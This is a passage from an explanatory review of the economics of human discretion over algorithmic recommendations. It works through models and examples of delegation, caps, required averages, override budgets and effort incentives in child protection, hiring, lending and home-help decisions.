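The "only if" part of the proposition depends on the private signal having just two values. Suppose instead that the signal leads to a probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, each equally likely. The screener closes the report at 0.5, where the county would have investigated, yet delegation yields 0.17, which is more than 0.10. When the signal has more than two values, the county has to weigh the good decisions outside the interval against the bad ones inside it.

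### The same screener on different calls

Whether delegation helps also depends on how confident the algorithm is. Suppose the screener sees a worrying signal for 80 percent of dangerous homes and 20 percent of safe ones. Seeing the signal then multiplies the odds of danger by 4, and not seeing it divides them by 4. With the same thresholds as before, calls fall into four bands under Proposition 1.

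| Public posterior | What the screener does | Effect of delegating to her |
|---|---|---|
| Below 27% | Closes every report | None, since the county would too |
| 27% to 73% | Investigates only after a worrying signal | Gain |
| 73% to 86% | Investigates only after a worrying signal | Loss |
| Above 86% | Investigates every report | None, since the county would too |

In the third band, a reassuring signal lowers her estimate below her own threshold for investigating but not below the county's. At a public posterior of 80 percent, for example, her estimate falls to 50 percent, and delegation yields 0.37 instead of 0.40. The harm from a screener's reluctance to investigate therefore occurs in cases where the algorithm's output fairly strongly favors investigation.

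This is the basis of Xu's Proposition 9, on rules that always require a human to decide. Delegating is strictly worse than acting on the prediction at some public posteriors, unless the two sides have the same threshold or the person's signal can settle the matter for certain. Xu reads the European Union's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems as a rule of this kind, though oversight need not mean that a person decides every case. The proposition doesn't establish how many cases fall in the harmful band. If an agency's scores were seldom between 73 and 86 percent, a rule requiring a human would do it little harm.

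### When knowing more makes things worse

A better-informed screener is not necessarily safer to trust. The table shows what the county gets by delegating at a public posterior of 0.62. The screener has more information in each row than in the row above.

| Screener's possible posteriors | Yield from delegating |
|---|---|
| 0.62 only (she knows nothing extra) | 0.22 |
| 0.61 or 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 0.55 or 0.70 | 0.14 |
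| 0.30 or 0.80 | 0.26 |

An uninformed screener investigates every case, as the county wants, because her estimate of 0.62 is above her threshold. Slightly better information doesn't change her decisions. But when a mildly reassuring signal can lower her estimate to 0.55, she starts closing reports that the county would investigate, and these make up more than half the cases. Her knowledge helps only when her reassuring signal is strong enough to convince the county too.

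Xu proves that this dip can occur only where both sides initially agree on the action the decision-maker likes less. The dip also disappears if the county can keep the decision, since it can always fall back on 0.22. If the county must delegate, giving its staff better records or longer calls could make its decisions worse.

When the disagreement interval widens because the screener's threshold changes, the county never gains, and often its yield stays the same. With posteriors of 0.2 and 0.8, she makes the same choices whether her threshold is 0.6 or 0.75. If her threshold rises above 0.8, she stops investigating and the yield falls from 0.20 to zero. But the interval can also widen because the county comes to value investigations more, and the county can then be better off. If each investigation becomes worth an extra 0.1, the county's threshold falls to 0.3, and the yield from delegation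 at the same posteriors rises from 0.20 to 0.25.

### How accurate the algorithm should be

So far the algorithm's prediction has been fixed. Xu also lets the principal choose how informative to make it, up to some maximum, and the decision-maker knows what the principal chose. Economists call this a persuasion problem because the principal can influence the decision-maker by choosing what she will learn. If the algorithm could reveal the truth, the principal would have it do so and never delegate. When the maximum falls short of that, the principal is sometimes better off with an algorithm that is less accurate than it could be.

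This example uses the screener from the four bands and assumes that 40 percent of all calls concern dangerous homes. The most accurate algorithm available predicts 0.20 for two thirds of calls and 0.80 for the rest. The county can act on each prediction or delegate, whichever is better.

| Algorithm | Predictions | Yield to the county |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 for every call | 0.144 |
| Most accurate | 0.20 or 0.80 | 0.133 |
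| Weakened low prediction | 0.27 or 0.80 | 0.152 |

With no algorithm, the screener investigates whenever she has a worrying signal. With the most accurate algorithm, a low prediction lowers her estimate so much that a worrying signal raises it only to 0.50, and she closes the report. The county would have investigated at 0.50, so her knowledge is wasted on two thirds of calls. Asking her about the signal wouldn't help, because she would call it reassuring to avoid the work. This is an instance of Proposition 10, that providing no algorithm can be strictly better than providing the most informative one.

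The third algorithm raises the low prediction to 0.27. A worrying signal then brings the screener exactly to her threshold of 0.6. Xu assumes that an indifferent decision-maker does what the principal prefers, so the screener investigates. Her private signal affects the decision again, and the county can still act directly on the high predictions.

Proposition 8 gives the condition under which such weakening helps the county. On a graph of the county's yield against the public posterior, the yield jumps upwards at 0.27, because from there on a worrying signal is enough to make the screener act. Maximum accuracy is best if a curve that never bends downwards can pass through three points on this graph, the jump and the most accurate algorithm's two predictions. Otherwise, the county should keep one prediction as strong as possible and weaken the other to the point of the jump. For an algorithm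 that starts above the jump, as here, this means very few false alarms and a moderate number of missed dangers.

Algorithms of middling accuracy therefore cause the trouble. A weak algorithm does no harm because it can't change the screener's decision, and a strong one leaves little to disagree about. If the best available predictions were 0.05 and 0.95, full accuracy would yield 0.21, and weakening the low prediction would reduce this to 0.16.

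Weakening the algorithm this way would be hard to defend in practice. To turn 0.20 into 0.27, the county would have to randomly choose 28 percent of the calls that deserve a high prediction and label them low, even though four in five of those homes are dangerous. Xu also suggests that users might detect an algorithm designed this way and stop trusting it. The result is more useful as a warning that greater accuracy can make decisions worse if nobody deals with the screener's reluctance.

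Xu suggests that misalignment explains why accurate tools have so often failed to improve the decisions of doctors and judges. That may be part of the reason, but results would also be disappointing if people shared the principal's aims and averaged their own guess with the algorithm's. We can't tell which explanation is right from a poor overall result.

### Knowing how good the person's information is

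The calculations assume that both the county and the screener know how informative her signal is. If she underrates it, delegation can fail even when her information is excellent. Suppose that at a public posterior of 0.5 her signal justifies moving to 0.2 or 0.8, but she trusts it so little that she moves only to 0.45 or 0.55. Neither reaches her threshold, so she closes every report and the county gains nothing.

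In this example, overrating a weak signal does harm, but overrating a good one doesn't. If her signal is good and she moves to 0.05 or 0.95, she makes the same choices as a screener who judges it correctly, and the county still gets 0.20. If her signal justifies only 0.45 or 0.55 but she moves to 0.2 or 0.8, she closes half the reports on very little evidence, and the yield is 0.075, less than the 0.10 from acting directly. *Confidence and Organizations* (2026) finds a similar asymmetry in a different model, where delegating to an extremely underconfident agent who is biased on average is never best, but delegating to an extremely overconfident one can be. Overconfidence may be the more common problem, since Agarwal and Moehring's fact-checkers overrated their own evidence.

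Dessein's comparison depends less on the quality of the person's information. Ottaviani supposes that the person knows the truth with some probability and otherwise receives a random signal that she cannot tell from a real one. Delegating to her still beats asking her whenever asking yields any information. With a bias of 10 hours, asking yields information only if her signal is real at least 40 percent of the time.

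*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers a principal and an agent who share the same payoffs but may hold different beliefs. It shows that a principal who is unsure what the agent believes should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if she totally trusts the agent, meaning that whenever she learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least a certain amount, she comes to expect the same. Few people would pass that test, but an agency granting an override right for one type of decision can require much less trust.

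### Paying for honesty or changing the person's aims

None of these models lets the principal pay for good reports or good decisions. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, write that a defining feature of delegation problems is that the principal cannot promise payments that depend on the outcome, and they give public regulators as an example. The same description fits courts and child-protection agencies. A county could hardly pay a judge by the number of releases, and it often never learns whether closing a child-protection report was a mistake.

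Even where payment is possible, paying for honesty can cost more than it is worth. Ottaviani shows that a principal can make the adviser's reports fully truthful by paying more for lower figures, which cancels the gain from exaggerating. In the home-help example, if the county can't charge the caseworker a fee for reporting, these payments are as bad for it as an average squared error of 1,000. Letting the caseworker give 10 hours too many produces a squared error of only 100.

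The principal could instead try to change what the decision-maker wants. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) models training, workplace culture, recruitment and internal controls as costly ways of moving an agent's preferences part of the way towards the principal's. In Xu's setting, the benefits of these efforts can arrive all at once. For the screener whose signal leads to 0.55 or 0.70, lowering her threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 achieves nothing, because she still closes the report at 0.55. Lowering it to 0.54 restores the whole yield of 0.22.

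### When the bias is unknown

Dessein's result depends most on the assumption that the principal knows the bias. Suppose the county knows that a caseworker's preferred figure is off by 10 hours but thinks she is equally likely to be too generous or too strict. A report of 60 may come from a generous caseworker who sees a need of 50 or from a strict one who sees a need of 70. The county's best guess is 60, so it grants what she reports, and neither type has reason to exaggerate. This works except at the extremes. A report of 95 could come only from a generous caseworker, since a strict one never wants to give more than 90. So the county never grants more than 90 hours and, for the same reason, never fewer than 10.

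By Ottaviani's formula, asking now has an average squared error of 87, down from 308 when the county knew she was generous and below the 100 for free delegation. Rush, Smirnov and Wait likewise find in *Communication breakdown* that a decision-maker who is unsure of an expert's bias may do better to keep control and ask for advice.

Full honesty depends on the county not knowing the direction of the caseworker's bias. If she may be generous or neutral but never strict, the county will again want to discount her reports, and she will no longer be fully honest. Ottaviani conjectures that delegation is still better in that case when the bias is small. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) shows that a principal that knows only the largest possible upward bias can best limit discretion by using the rule designed for that bias, which also protects against all smaller ones.

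In a yes-or-no decision, the principal may not need to know the bias precisely. If the screener's signal moves the posterior to 0.2 or 0.8, delegation yields 0.20 for any threshold between the two. The county only has to worry that the screener's threshold is above 0.8, because then she will never investigate. At a public posterior of 0.5, delegation beats acting directly as long as the probability of such a threshold is below one half. When the signal is weak, the exact threshold matters much more.

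Her past decisions may not reveal her threshold because, as Xu acknowledges, it is hard to separate a person's bias from her private information. Hajiaghayi and Shin review a method by which a principal learns over repeated rounds of delegation, even when the agent plans ahead. But such models typically let the principal check what the proposed action is worth, and a county can't do that for a report it has closed.

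Laboratory evidence suggests that asking the informed person can work better than the simplest predictions imply. In an experiment by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, a manager had to pick one of three projects, and only a worker knew which of four situations applied. In three of the situations, both preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favourite paid her 120 and the worker 10, the worker's favourite paid her 10 and the worker 120, and a compromise paid each 80. The manager could ask the worker for a message or let the worker choose, with or without ruling out some projects.

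Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's, and distorted it when their interests conflicted. Overall, their messages carried more information than the main theoretical benchmarks predicted. Managers often kept the decision and relied on the workers' messages, and they showed no clear tendency to delegate more as conflict became less likely.

Reports may stay more informative if some officials are trusting. Ottaviani showed how this can happen when the bias is known. Suppose half the officials who receive the caseworker's reports take them at face value, and she can't tell which half. She now has a reason to limit her exaggeration, because if she exaggerated too much, a trusting official would give the family far more hours than even she wants. She adds 20 hours to every report. The sceptical officials subtract 20 and learn the true need, while the trusting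 ones give 20 hours too many. The average squared error is 200, which is better than the 308 when every official is sceptical but worse than the 100 from letting her decide.

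## How much discretion should be allowed?

A principal can grant a partial right to override by setting a limit in advance and letting the decision-maker choose freely within it. The principal can't observe her reasons for departing from a recommendation, so the limit has to be based on something observable, such as how far or how often she departs.

### A cap on the decision

The simplest limit is a cap, such as a maximum number of hours of home help. The textbook version keeps the earlier home-help example and its squared-error loss, but spreads needs evenly from 0 to 1 and assumes the decision-maker always wants to give *b* too much. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) credits Bengt Holmström with proving in 1977 that the best rule in this case is to let her choose any amount within a single interval. Because she always wants to give too much, only the top of the interval matters.

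Suppose the bias *b* is 0.2. Under a cap, she gives each person 0.2 more than they need, or the cap if that is lower. Moving the cap affects only the people it applies to, so the best cap equals their average need. A cap of 0.8 meets that condition, because it applies to everyone who needs more than 0.6, and the average need between 0.6 and 1 is 0.8. The same reasoning gives a best cap of 1 − *b* for any bias below 0.5.

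| Rule | What a person receives | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No discretion | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Full discretion | Their need plus 0.2 | 0.040 |
| Cap of 0.8 | Their need plus 0.2, but never more than 0.8 | 0.029 |

With the cap, 60 percent of people still get 0.2 too much, a squared loss of 0.04. The average loss for the other 40 percent is a third of that. Nobody's error is larger than under full discretion, but some people now get too little help instead of too much. For example, a person who needs 1.0 gets 0.8 instead of 1.2. Squared loss counts these two errors as equally bad, so a county that thinks too little help is worse than too much should set the cap higher.

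A cap also makes it worth delegating to more biased people. When the county could only choose between full discretion and none, delegating stopped being worthwhile at a bias of about 29 hours out of 100. With the right cap, some discretion is worthwhile up to a bias of 50 hours. The right cap falls as the bias grows, which fits Holmström's more general finding, as Hajiaghayi and Shin summarise it, that discretion should increase as the two sides' preferences get closer.

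The same formula shows how far a person should be allowed to depart from an algorithm. Suppose a model recommends 50 hours for a family, and the true need is equally likely to be anywhere within 20 hours of that. If the caseworker wants to give 10 hours more than the family needs, the best cap is 60 hours. The permitted increase over the recommendation is the model's margin of error minus the caseworker's bias. If a better model reduces the margin to 10 hours, the permitted increase falls to zero.

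She should still be free to go below 50 hours by any amount, because someone who tends to be generous but grants less must have seen a low need. A rule that lets staff change a recommendation by at most 10 hours either way would lose that information.

The county has to know the size and direction of the bias to set the cap. If it sets a cap of 0.8 for a caseworker who wants to give 0.4 too much, the expected loss is 0.088, slightly worse than giving everyone 0.5. Capping an unbiased caseworker at 0.8 does much less harm, raising the expected loss from 0 to 0.003. If the caseworker is too strict, the cap has no effect, and the county needs a floor instead.

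*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that a single interval is the best set of options when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. If the bias is constant, Ball and Gao's condition is that high needs must not become rare too quickly, which is easier to meet when the bias is smaller. They also cite an earlier result that offering only two permitted decisions can be better if the bias varies strongly from case to case.

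The principal also has to keep its promise not to interfere below the cap. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, study a principal that deals with a series of short-lived agents. They find that if the bias is small, the principal does best to let agents decide up to a threshold.

All of this assumes the decision-maker already knows the right amount. Ball and Gao consider a decision-maker who must make an effort to learn it. They show that if the bias is small enough, the principal should keep the cap and also ban the decisions below it that a person would choose without making that effort.

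Take the caseworker who wants to give 10 hours too many. If she hasn't visited the family, her best guess at the need is 50 hours, so she wants to give 60. If the county bans every figure from 51 to 70, she will give 50, because 71 is further from 60. The county then gets the figure it would have chosen itself, and she has more reason to visit because she dislikes giving 50. But if she visits and finds a need of 55, she must still give 50 or 71.

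Banning the choice a caseworker would make without gathering information would hurt the county more if she were unbiased, because the county would prefer the same uninformed choice and the ban would hurt them both. Ball and Gao prove that a principal therefore prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one when the burden of gathering information falls within a certain range.

### A required average

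A firm can't cap a single hiring decision, because the applicant either gets the job or doesn't, but it can limit a manager's many hiring decisions as a group. Frankel (2019), in *Selecting Applicants*, studies a firm that knows every applicant's test score and a manager who also interviews them. How much she likes an applicant depends on the applicant's quality and on her personal bias for or against them. The firm fixes the number of hires and lets her pick anyone, as long as the average test score of her hires is high enough.

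Suppose a manager must hire ten people with an average score of at least 70, and her current choices average exactly 70. If she replaces someone who scored 70 with someone who scored 50, the average falls to 68, so she must also replace another 70 with a 90. She had already chosen that 70 over the 90, so she will make both changes only if she likes the low scorer enough to make up for it. An applicant who scored 60 would leave her only 10 points to make up, instead of 20. Under this rule, she must offset each point an applicant falls below 70 by hiring higher scorers in place of people she preferred.

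The manager can still accept that tradeoff to hire a friend, so the firm has to decide how much weight to give her enthusiasm. Among applicants with the same score, she likes some more than others, partly because of what she learned in the interview and partly because of personal taste. In Frankel's main case, where quality, measurement errors and biases all follow bell curves, if information and taste contribute equally to this variation, the firm should treat half of any difference in her enthusiasm as a difference in quality.

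The table applies Frankel's formulas to a firm that hires half its applicants using an equally accurate test and interview. The error in each has the same variance as applicant quality. Scores and quality are measured in standard deviations above the average applicant.

| Variation due to taste, compared with private information | Average score she would choose | Average score the firm should require | Quality if the test decides | Quality if she chooses freely | Quality with the required average |
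|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Equal | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Six times as large | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.58 |

As the manager becomes more biased, she wants a lower average test score among her hires, and the firm should require a higher one. The most it could require is 0.80, which would force her to hire strictly by the test. In the last row, letting her choose freely is much worse than using the test alone, but letting her choose subject to the required average is slightly better. A firm that compared only full discretion with none would have used the test alone.

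Frankel proves that no other rule does better if two conditions hold. The firm must know how informed and how biased the manager is, and among applicants with the same score, the ones she likes more must be better on average. The second condition would fail if the applicants she liked most were usually her relatives. If the firm has several kinds of hard information, such as test results and years of experience, it first has to combine them into a suitable score.

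A firm that doesn't know its managers so well can't tell whether a manager who wants a low average is perceptive or partial. If the firm is unsure only how partial she is, it should set the same average for everyone. If it is unsure how perceptive she is, a minimum average can be better than a fixed one, because a manager who learned little from her interviews will choose to exceed the minimum. Frankel shows that a minimum is optimal in this case if the firm's beliefs about its managers meet some further conditions.

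These proofs assume an unlimited pool of applicants, but the rule also does well in small ones. In Frankel's calculations for pools of 12 to 96 applicants, with a third of them hired, the rule achieved a large share of the best possible result. It also did better than setting a separate acceptance rate for each band of scores. Bands limit how many low scorers a manager can hire, even if she meets several impressive ones, whereas an average lets her take them all if she balances them with enough high scorers.

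A fixed minimum for the average score can be too high in a year when few applicants score well, so the firm may need to adjust it to the pool. The firm also has to fix the number of hires. Otherwise, the manager could restore the average by creating extra posts for high scorers, without giving up anyone she wanted.

### A fixed number of overrides

When decisions must meet a required average, a large exception uses up more of the allowed discretion than a small one, but every exception counts equally against an override budget. A decision-maker with a budget therefore has to judge whether a better use for an override will come along later. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how she should make that judgement.

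In each period of the model, two households arrive and a housing programme has one place. By default, the worse-off household gets it. The caseworker may override the default and give the place to the other household, which is an improvement if that household would benefit more. Each household is equally likely to be the one that would benefit more, so half the time an override would gain nothing.

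The caseworker should override the algorithm when the gain from doing so is at least as large as the value of saving that override for later. This threshold is lower when she has more overrides left, and it is zero in the last period because she can't use a saved override after that.

Suppose she has one override for two periods. In each period, the gain from using it is 0 with probability 1/2, and otherwise 2 or 10 with equal chance. If she saves it, she can expect a gain of

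½ × 0 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 10 = 3

in the second period. Her threshold in the first period is therefore 3, so she passes up a gain of 2 and takes a gain of 10. This policy yields 4.75 on average, compared with 4.5 if she used the override at the first opportunity.

How often she should override depends on how unequal the gains are. The three cases below all have an average gain of 3 per period, so the threshold is always 3.

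| Possible gains, besides 0 | Chance of using the override in the first period |
|---|---|
| 5 or 7, with probability 1/4 each | 50% |
| 2 or 10, with probability 1/4 each | 25% |
| 2 with probability 0.48, or 102 with probability 0.02 | 2% |

If most of the benefit comes from rare, very large gains, a caseworker with a limited number of overrides should almost always wait to use one. Multiplying every gain by a thousand would not change how often she should wait, because the gain needed to justify an override would rise by the same factor. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for any number of periods and overrides. In their simulation with 20 periods and five overrides, a caseworker who faced rare large gains kept most of her overrides for the final periods, while one who faced fairly even gains used them at a nearly constant rate.

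A caseworker who seldom overrides the algorithm may be saving her limited overrides for an emergency, so an agency should not assume she has little to contribute. To set a sensible limit, the agency has to know how often an override would greatly improve a decision, which is difficult if the facts that would justify the override never enter its records.

The caseworker in this model wants what the agency wants, so an override budget can only do harm. With unlimited overrides, she would have produced 6 instead of 4.75. Pokharel and colleagues treat the budget as a consequence of limited housing, staff time and managers' patience, and don't recommend it as a way to control bias.

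A budget can serve that purpose, however, if the overrides that the decision-maker values least are the ones that hurt the principal. Suppose the caseworker sees the same gains of 2 and 10 as before, but the smaller one is only a convenience to her and leaves the agency 4 worse off. Unlimited overrides are then worth 3 to the agency over the two periods. A budget of one raises this to about 3.6, because she won't use it for convenience in the first period. If she valued the harmful overrides most, she would use the budget mainly for those.

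Under a budget, similar people also get different treatment depending on when they arrive. In the two-period example, a household with a gain of 2 gets no help in the first period, but an identical household gets help in the second if the override is still unused. If the override has been used, even a household with a gain of 10 gets nothing.

Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with 2008 to 2014 records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers placed households either in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The researchers counted how often placements differed from a baseline and related this to how many households had recently left each service.

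After weeks when more households left transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to place a household in a shelter if the baseline favoured transitional housing. The odds were 19 percent lower for each increase of 4.4 departures, a typical week-to-week variation. There was weak evidence that caseworkers were also somewhat more likely to move households up from a shelter placement. Both kinds of override were more common on Mondays, with odds 24 percent higher than from Tuesday to Friday, and more common in October, when the federal financial year begins, than in most later months.

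The data can't show that caseworkers were spending a budget more freely when they had more of it, although it looks that way. The caseworkers had no algorithm to override. The researchers built the baseline by fitting a short decision tree to the caseworkers' own placements, so an "override" here is a departure from what caseworkers usually did with similar households. The researchers also couldn't observe what anyone gained from a placement. The link with free places would also appear if caseworkers responded to scarcity one case at a time. The Monday peak may reflect households that waited over the weekend and arrived in worse condition.

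### A rule that applies only some of the time

Sometimes the person the decision is about has private information. People who apply for loans or insurance know things about themselves that the company doesn't, and they can answer its questions in whatever way suits them.

*Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) examines a system in which software applies a fixed rule to some share of cases and a human decides the rest freely. Applicants answer before they know whether the software or the human will decide their case. The human shares the principal's goals and understands how applicants tend to answer. The risk here is that applicants will game the rule, and human discretion is meant to change what they say.

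With full automation, the company can't be sure of learning anything. If a lender's software grants larger loans for one answer, everyone will give that answer. If it treats all answers equally, applicants have no reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

A simplified version of Iakovlev's main example shows how human discretion helps. Applicants are either strong or weak, and all want the largest loan they can get. The lender can grant anything from nothing to a full loan, and wants to give strong applicants a full loan and weak ones nothing. Each applicant chooses form A or form B. Software decides half the time, granting nothing for form A and a full loan for form B. A loan officer decides the other half.

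Applicants will keep using both forms only if they expect the same result from each. The software gives a full loan to applicants who use form B and nothing to those who use form A, so the officer must do the reverse. She will do this only if she is certain that everyone who chose A is strong and everyone who chose B is weak. So if applicants use both forms, the officer can tell strong applicants from weak ones perfectly by the form they chose, and the strong ones are those who chose the form that the software rejects.

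But the software gets every case wrong. The lender can limit the damage by automating more decisions and making the software's two responses more alike. If software decides 99 percent of cases, its response to form B needs to exceed its response to form A by only about 1 percent of a full loan. Applicants still sort themselves, because the software's slightly larger response to B exactly offsets the small chance of meeting an officer who strongly prefers A.

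But if the software has to treat the two answers almost equally, it can't simply reward strong applicants. It can still use what it learns by offering options that differ in risk. Iakovlev illustrates this with an auditor that scores banks from 0 to 1 and believes a given bank has a 40 percent chance of having high standards. A bank that claims high standards gets a score of 1 with probability one third and otherwise 0, while a bank that admits to low standards gets a certain score of 1/9. Because the bank dislikes risk, it finds the two options equally attractive and loses nothing by being honest. If it is honest, the auditor's average payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.67. In bail or child protection, an agency could hardly justify deciding a person's case by lottery to encourage honest answers.

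Iakovlev judges each system by its worst outcome among those where applicants give at least two different answers. By this standard, full automation is never the best choice, although the human share can be as small as the principal likes. The best system asks a single yes-or-no question, because a longer list of answers gives applicants more ways to be vague. In an insurance example with three levels of risk, the insurer's payoff is about 0.21 if it learns nothing, while the mixed system guarantees about 0.23. Full automation could reach 0.27, but only if applicants cooperate.

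The guarantee does not cover the possibility that everyone gives the same answer. Iakovlev acknowledges that no system of this type can prevent this, and cites experimental evidence that people tend to avoid doing it. The share of cases the software decides also has to be right. In the loan example, if the software decided 60 percent of cases under the same rule, form B would always be the better choice and the lender would learn nothing. If it decided 40 percent, the forms would still reveal something, but less than before. A lender that is unsure of the right share should therefore err towards more human discretion.

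### Matching the limit to the decision

| Limit | Where it fits | What the principal must know |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | Decisions about an amount | The size and direction of the bias, and how uncertain the right amount is |
| Required average | Many yes-or-no decisions for a fixed number of places | The spread of scores, and how informed and biased the decision-maker is |
| Override budget | A long series of similar cases where few exceptions are worth making | How often large gains come up |
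| Rule with occasional discretion | Cases where interested applicants supply the facts | How applicants will answer, and how a human will interpret their answers |

A retailer can cap how far managers change a suggested price, because price changes can be any size and the company can learn from past sales whether its managers tend to price too low. A firm that fills dozens of similar posts can use a required average, but this would be a poor choice for a firm that hires one person at a time, which would have no other hires to balance an exception against.

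Limits on overrides are harder to apply in child protection. An agency might limit how many reports a supervisor can close each year when the algorithm recommends investigating, so that supervisors save these overrides for the clearest cases. Reaching the limit would lead to some needless investigations but would not leave a child in danger. It would be reckless to limit how often supervisors can investigate reports that the algorithm recommends closing, because a supervisor who had reached the limit would have to close a report even if she had good reason to think a child was at risk.

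None of the four limits suits bail decisions well. A judge usually has to choose between release and detention, there is no fixed number of releases, and a defendant's liberty shouldn't depend on how many exceptions the judge has already made that month. The limits also don't control who benefits from the exceptions, so a manager could meet a required average and still make every exception for people like herself.

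## How does the right to override change what people do?

Private information often takes work to gather. A manager learns about applicants by interviewing them and calling their former employers, and she has less reason to do either if an algorithm will probably make the choice anyway. The right to override therefore affects how much she learns, as well as how she can use what she learns.

Economists usually approach this question through Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A director who knows nothing about the applicants for a job will usually approve whomever the manager suggests, so the manager has real authority even though the director could refuse. Giving the manager formal authority too encourages her to search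 harder for candidates, because nobody can reject her choice. But the director then can't stop a choice that suits only the manager.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm in which an algorithm replaces the director. The algorithm is designed to meet the firm's aims but sometimes finds no answer, and the firm must choose whether the algorithm or the manager has the final say.

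### How hard people look

Suppose one applicant would be best for the firm and another would be best for the manager. Each side gets 1 from its own favourite. The firm gets α from the manager's favourite, and the manager gets β from the firm's. The closer α and β are to 1, the more closely the two sides agree. Leaving the post empty is worth 0 to both, and some of the other applicants are so bad that this is better than picking at random.

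The manager knows in advance the probability *E* that the algorithm identifies the firm's favourite. She then chooses her effort *e*, the probability that she finds out what each applicant is worth. This effort reduces her payoff by *e*²/2.

If the manager has the final say, she hires her own favourite when her search succeeds, and otherwise accepts the algorithm's recommendation if there is one. If the algorithm has the final say, the firm's favourite gets the job whenever the algorithm identifies that person, and the manager's suggestion counts only when it doesn't. The firm's expected payoffs are:

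- manager decides: *e*α + (1 − *e*)*E*
- algorithm decides: *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α

Let *E* be 0.4 and β be 0.5. A manager with the final say gets 1 if her search succeeds. If it fails, she can expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from the algorithm's recommendation, so success is worth an extra 0.8. With this cost function, the marginal cost of effort is *e*, so she increases her effort until *e* reaches 0.8. If the algorithm has the final say, her search matters only in the 60 percent of cases where the algorithm finds nothing, so she stops at 0.6.

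| | Manager decides | Algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's effort | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Firm's payoff if α = 0.8 | 0.720 | 0.688 |
| Firm's payoff if α = 0.5 | 0.480 | 0.580 |

When the manager's favourite is nearly as good for the firm as its own, the extra effort is worth more than the occasional self-serving choice. The balance tips at an α of about 0.73. If α is no higher than *E*, the algorithm should decide, however hard the manager would work. (The working paper also prints a shortcut for cases like this one, but it inverts the ratio of the two efforts and would favour the algorithm in both rows.)

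### When a better algorithm does harm

The manager's effort falls as the algorithm improves, no matter who decides. In the next table, α stays at 0.8 and β at 0.5, and only the algorithm's reliability changes.

| Reliability of the algorithm | Effort if manager decides | Firm's payoff | Effort if algorithm decides | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no algorithm) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
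| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

The firm is better off with no algorithm than with one that is less than 75 percent reliable. With an algorithm, the manager works less because she loses less if her search fails. She knows exactly how reliable the algorithm is, so excessive trust doesn't explain the drop in effort. She also chooses her effort before any recommendation arrives, so the firm couldn't restore that effort by hiding the recommendation until she had finished looking.

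The harm is this large because the manager would have done a perfect job alone. If effort cost her twice as much, she would find the answer only half the time without an algorithm, and the firm's payoff would be 0.40. The algorithm with a reliability of 0.4 would then raise the payoff to 0.56 if she kept the final say. Athey and colleagues show that a better algorithm always helps if the person's effort hardly responds to the algorithm's quality, or if her aims are so far from the firm's that her effort is worth little.

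They use these results to distinguish four types of AI that a firm might choose.

| | Make the algorithm as good as possible | Keep it worse than it could be |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
| Person decides | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

Replacement AI is so reliable that the person's effort no longer matters much. Augmentation AI suits a firm with a weak algorithm and staff who share the firm's goals and work almost as hard with the algorithm's help as without it. Unreliable AI has the final say, but the firm leaves it less reliable than it could be so that staff stay ready for the cases where it finds nothing.

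Antagonistic AI gives people a reason to work by recommending things they dislike. Suppose effort *e* reduces the manager's payoff by *e*², and her favourite candidate is as good for the firm as the firm's own favourite. With an unbiased algorithm of reliability 0.4, her effort is 0.4 and the firm gets 0.64. If the algorithm instead recommends someone who is worth 0.9 to the firm and almost nothing to her, she raises her effort to about 0.5 to avoid that person, and the firm gets about 0.68.

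It is hard to imagine a hospital or child-protection agency using either of the two deliberately flawed types, because it would have to explain to an injured person why it had chosen the worse tool. The model also leaves out professional pride and any direct check on effort, such as a rule that managers must interview every applicant. Its more practical lesson is that an agency should test a new algorithm together with the people who will use it, because their effort may change once they have it.

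### Losing practice

In the model, people choose how much effort to make separately for each decision. But people who rely on a tool for long enough may also lose some of the skill they would need to correct it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss of skill at four centres in Poland in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the screen during an examination and leaves the doctor to judge what they are.

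The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The centres still did some examinations without the software in the later period, so occasional unassisted cases may not be enough to preserve the skill.

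The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. It also measured what doctors saw with the software switched off. Someone with a right to override has to notice what the software misses while it is running, which is a different task, though it requires much the same skill.

### The price of disagreeing

Even a person who has worked through a decision herself may follow a recommendation she thinks is wrong, because she will have to answer for the result. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who shares the principal's aims but suffers an extra loss if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong.

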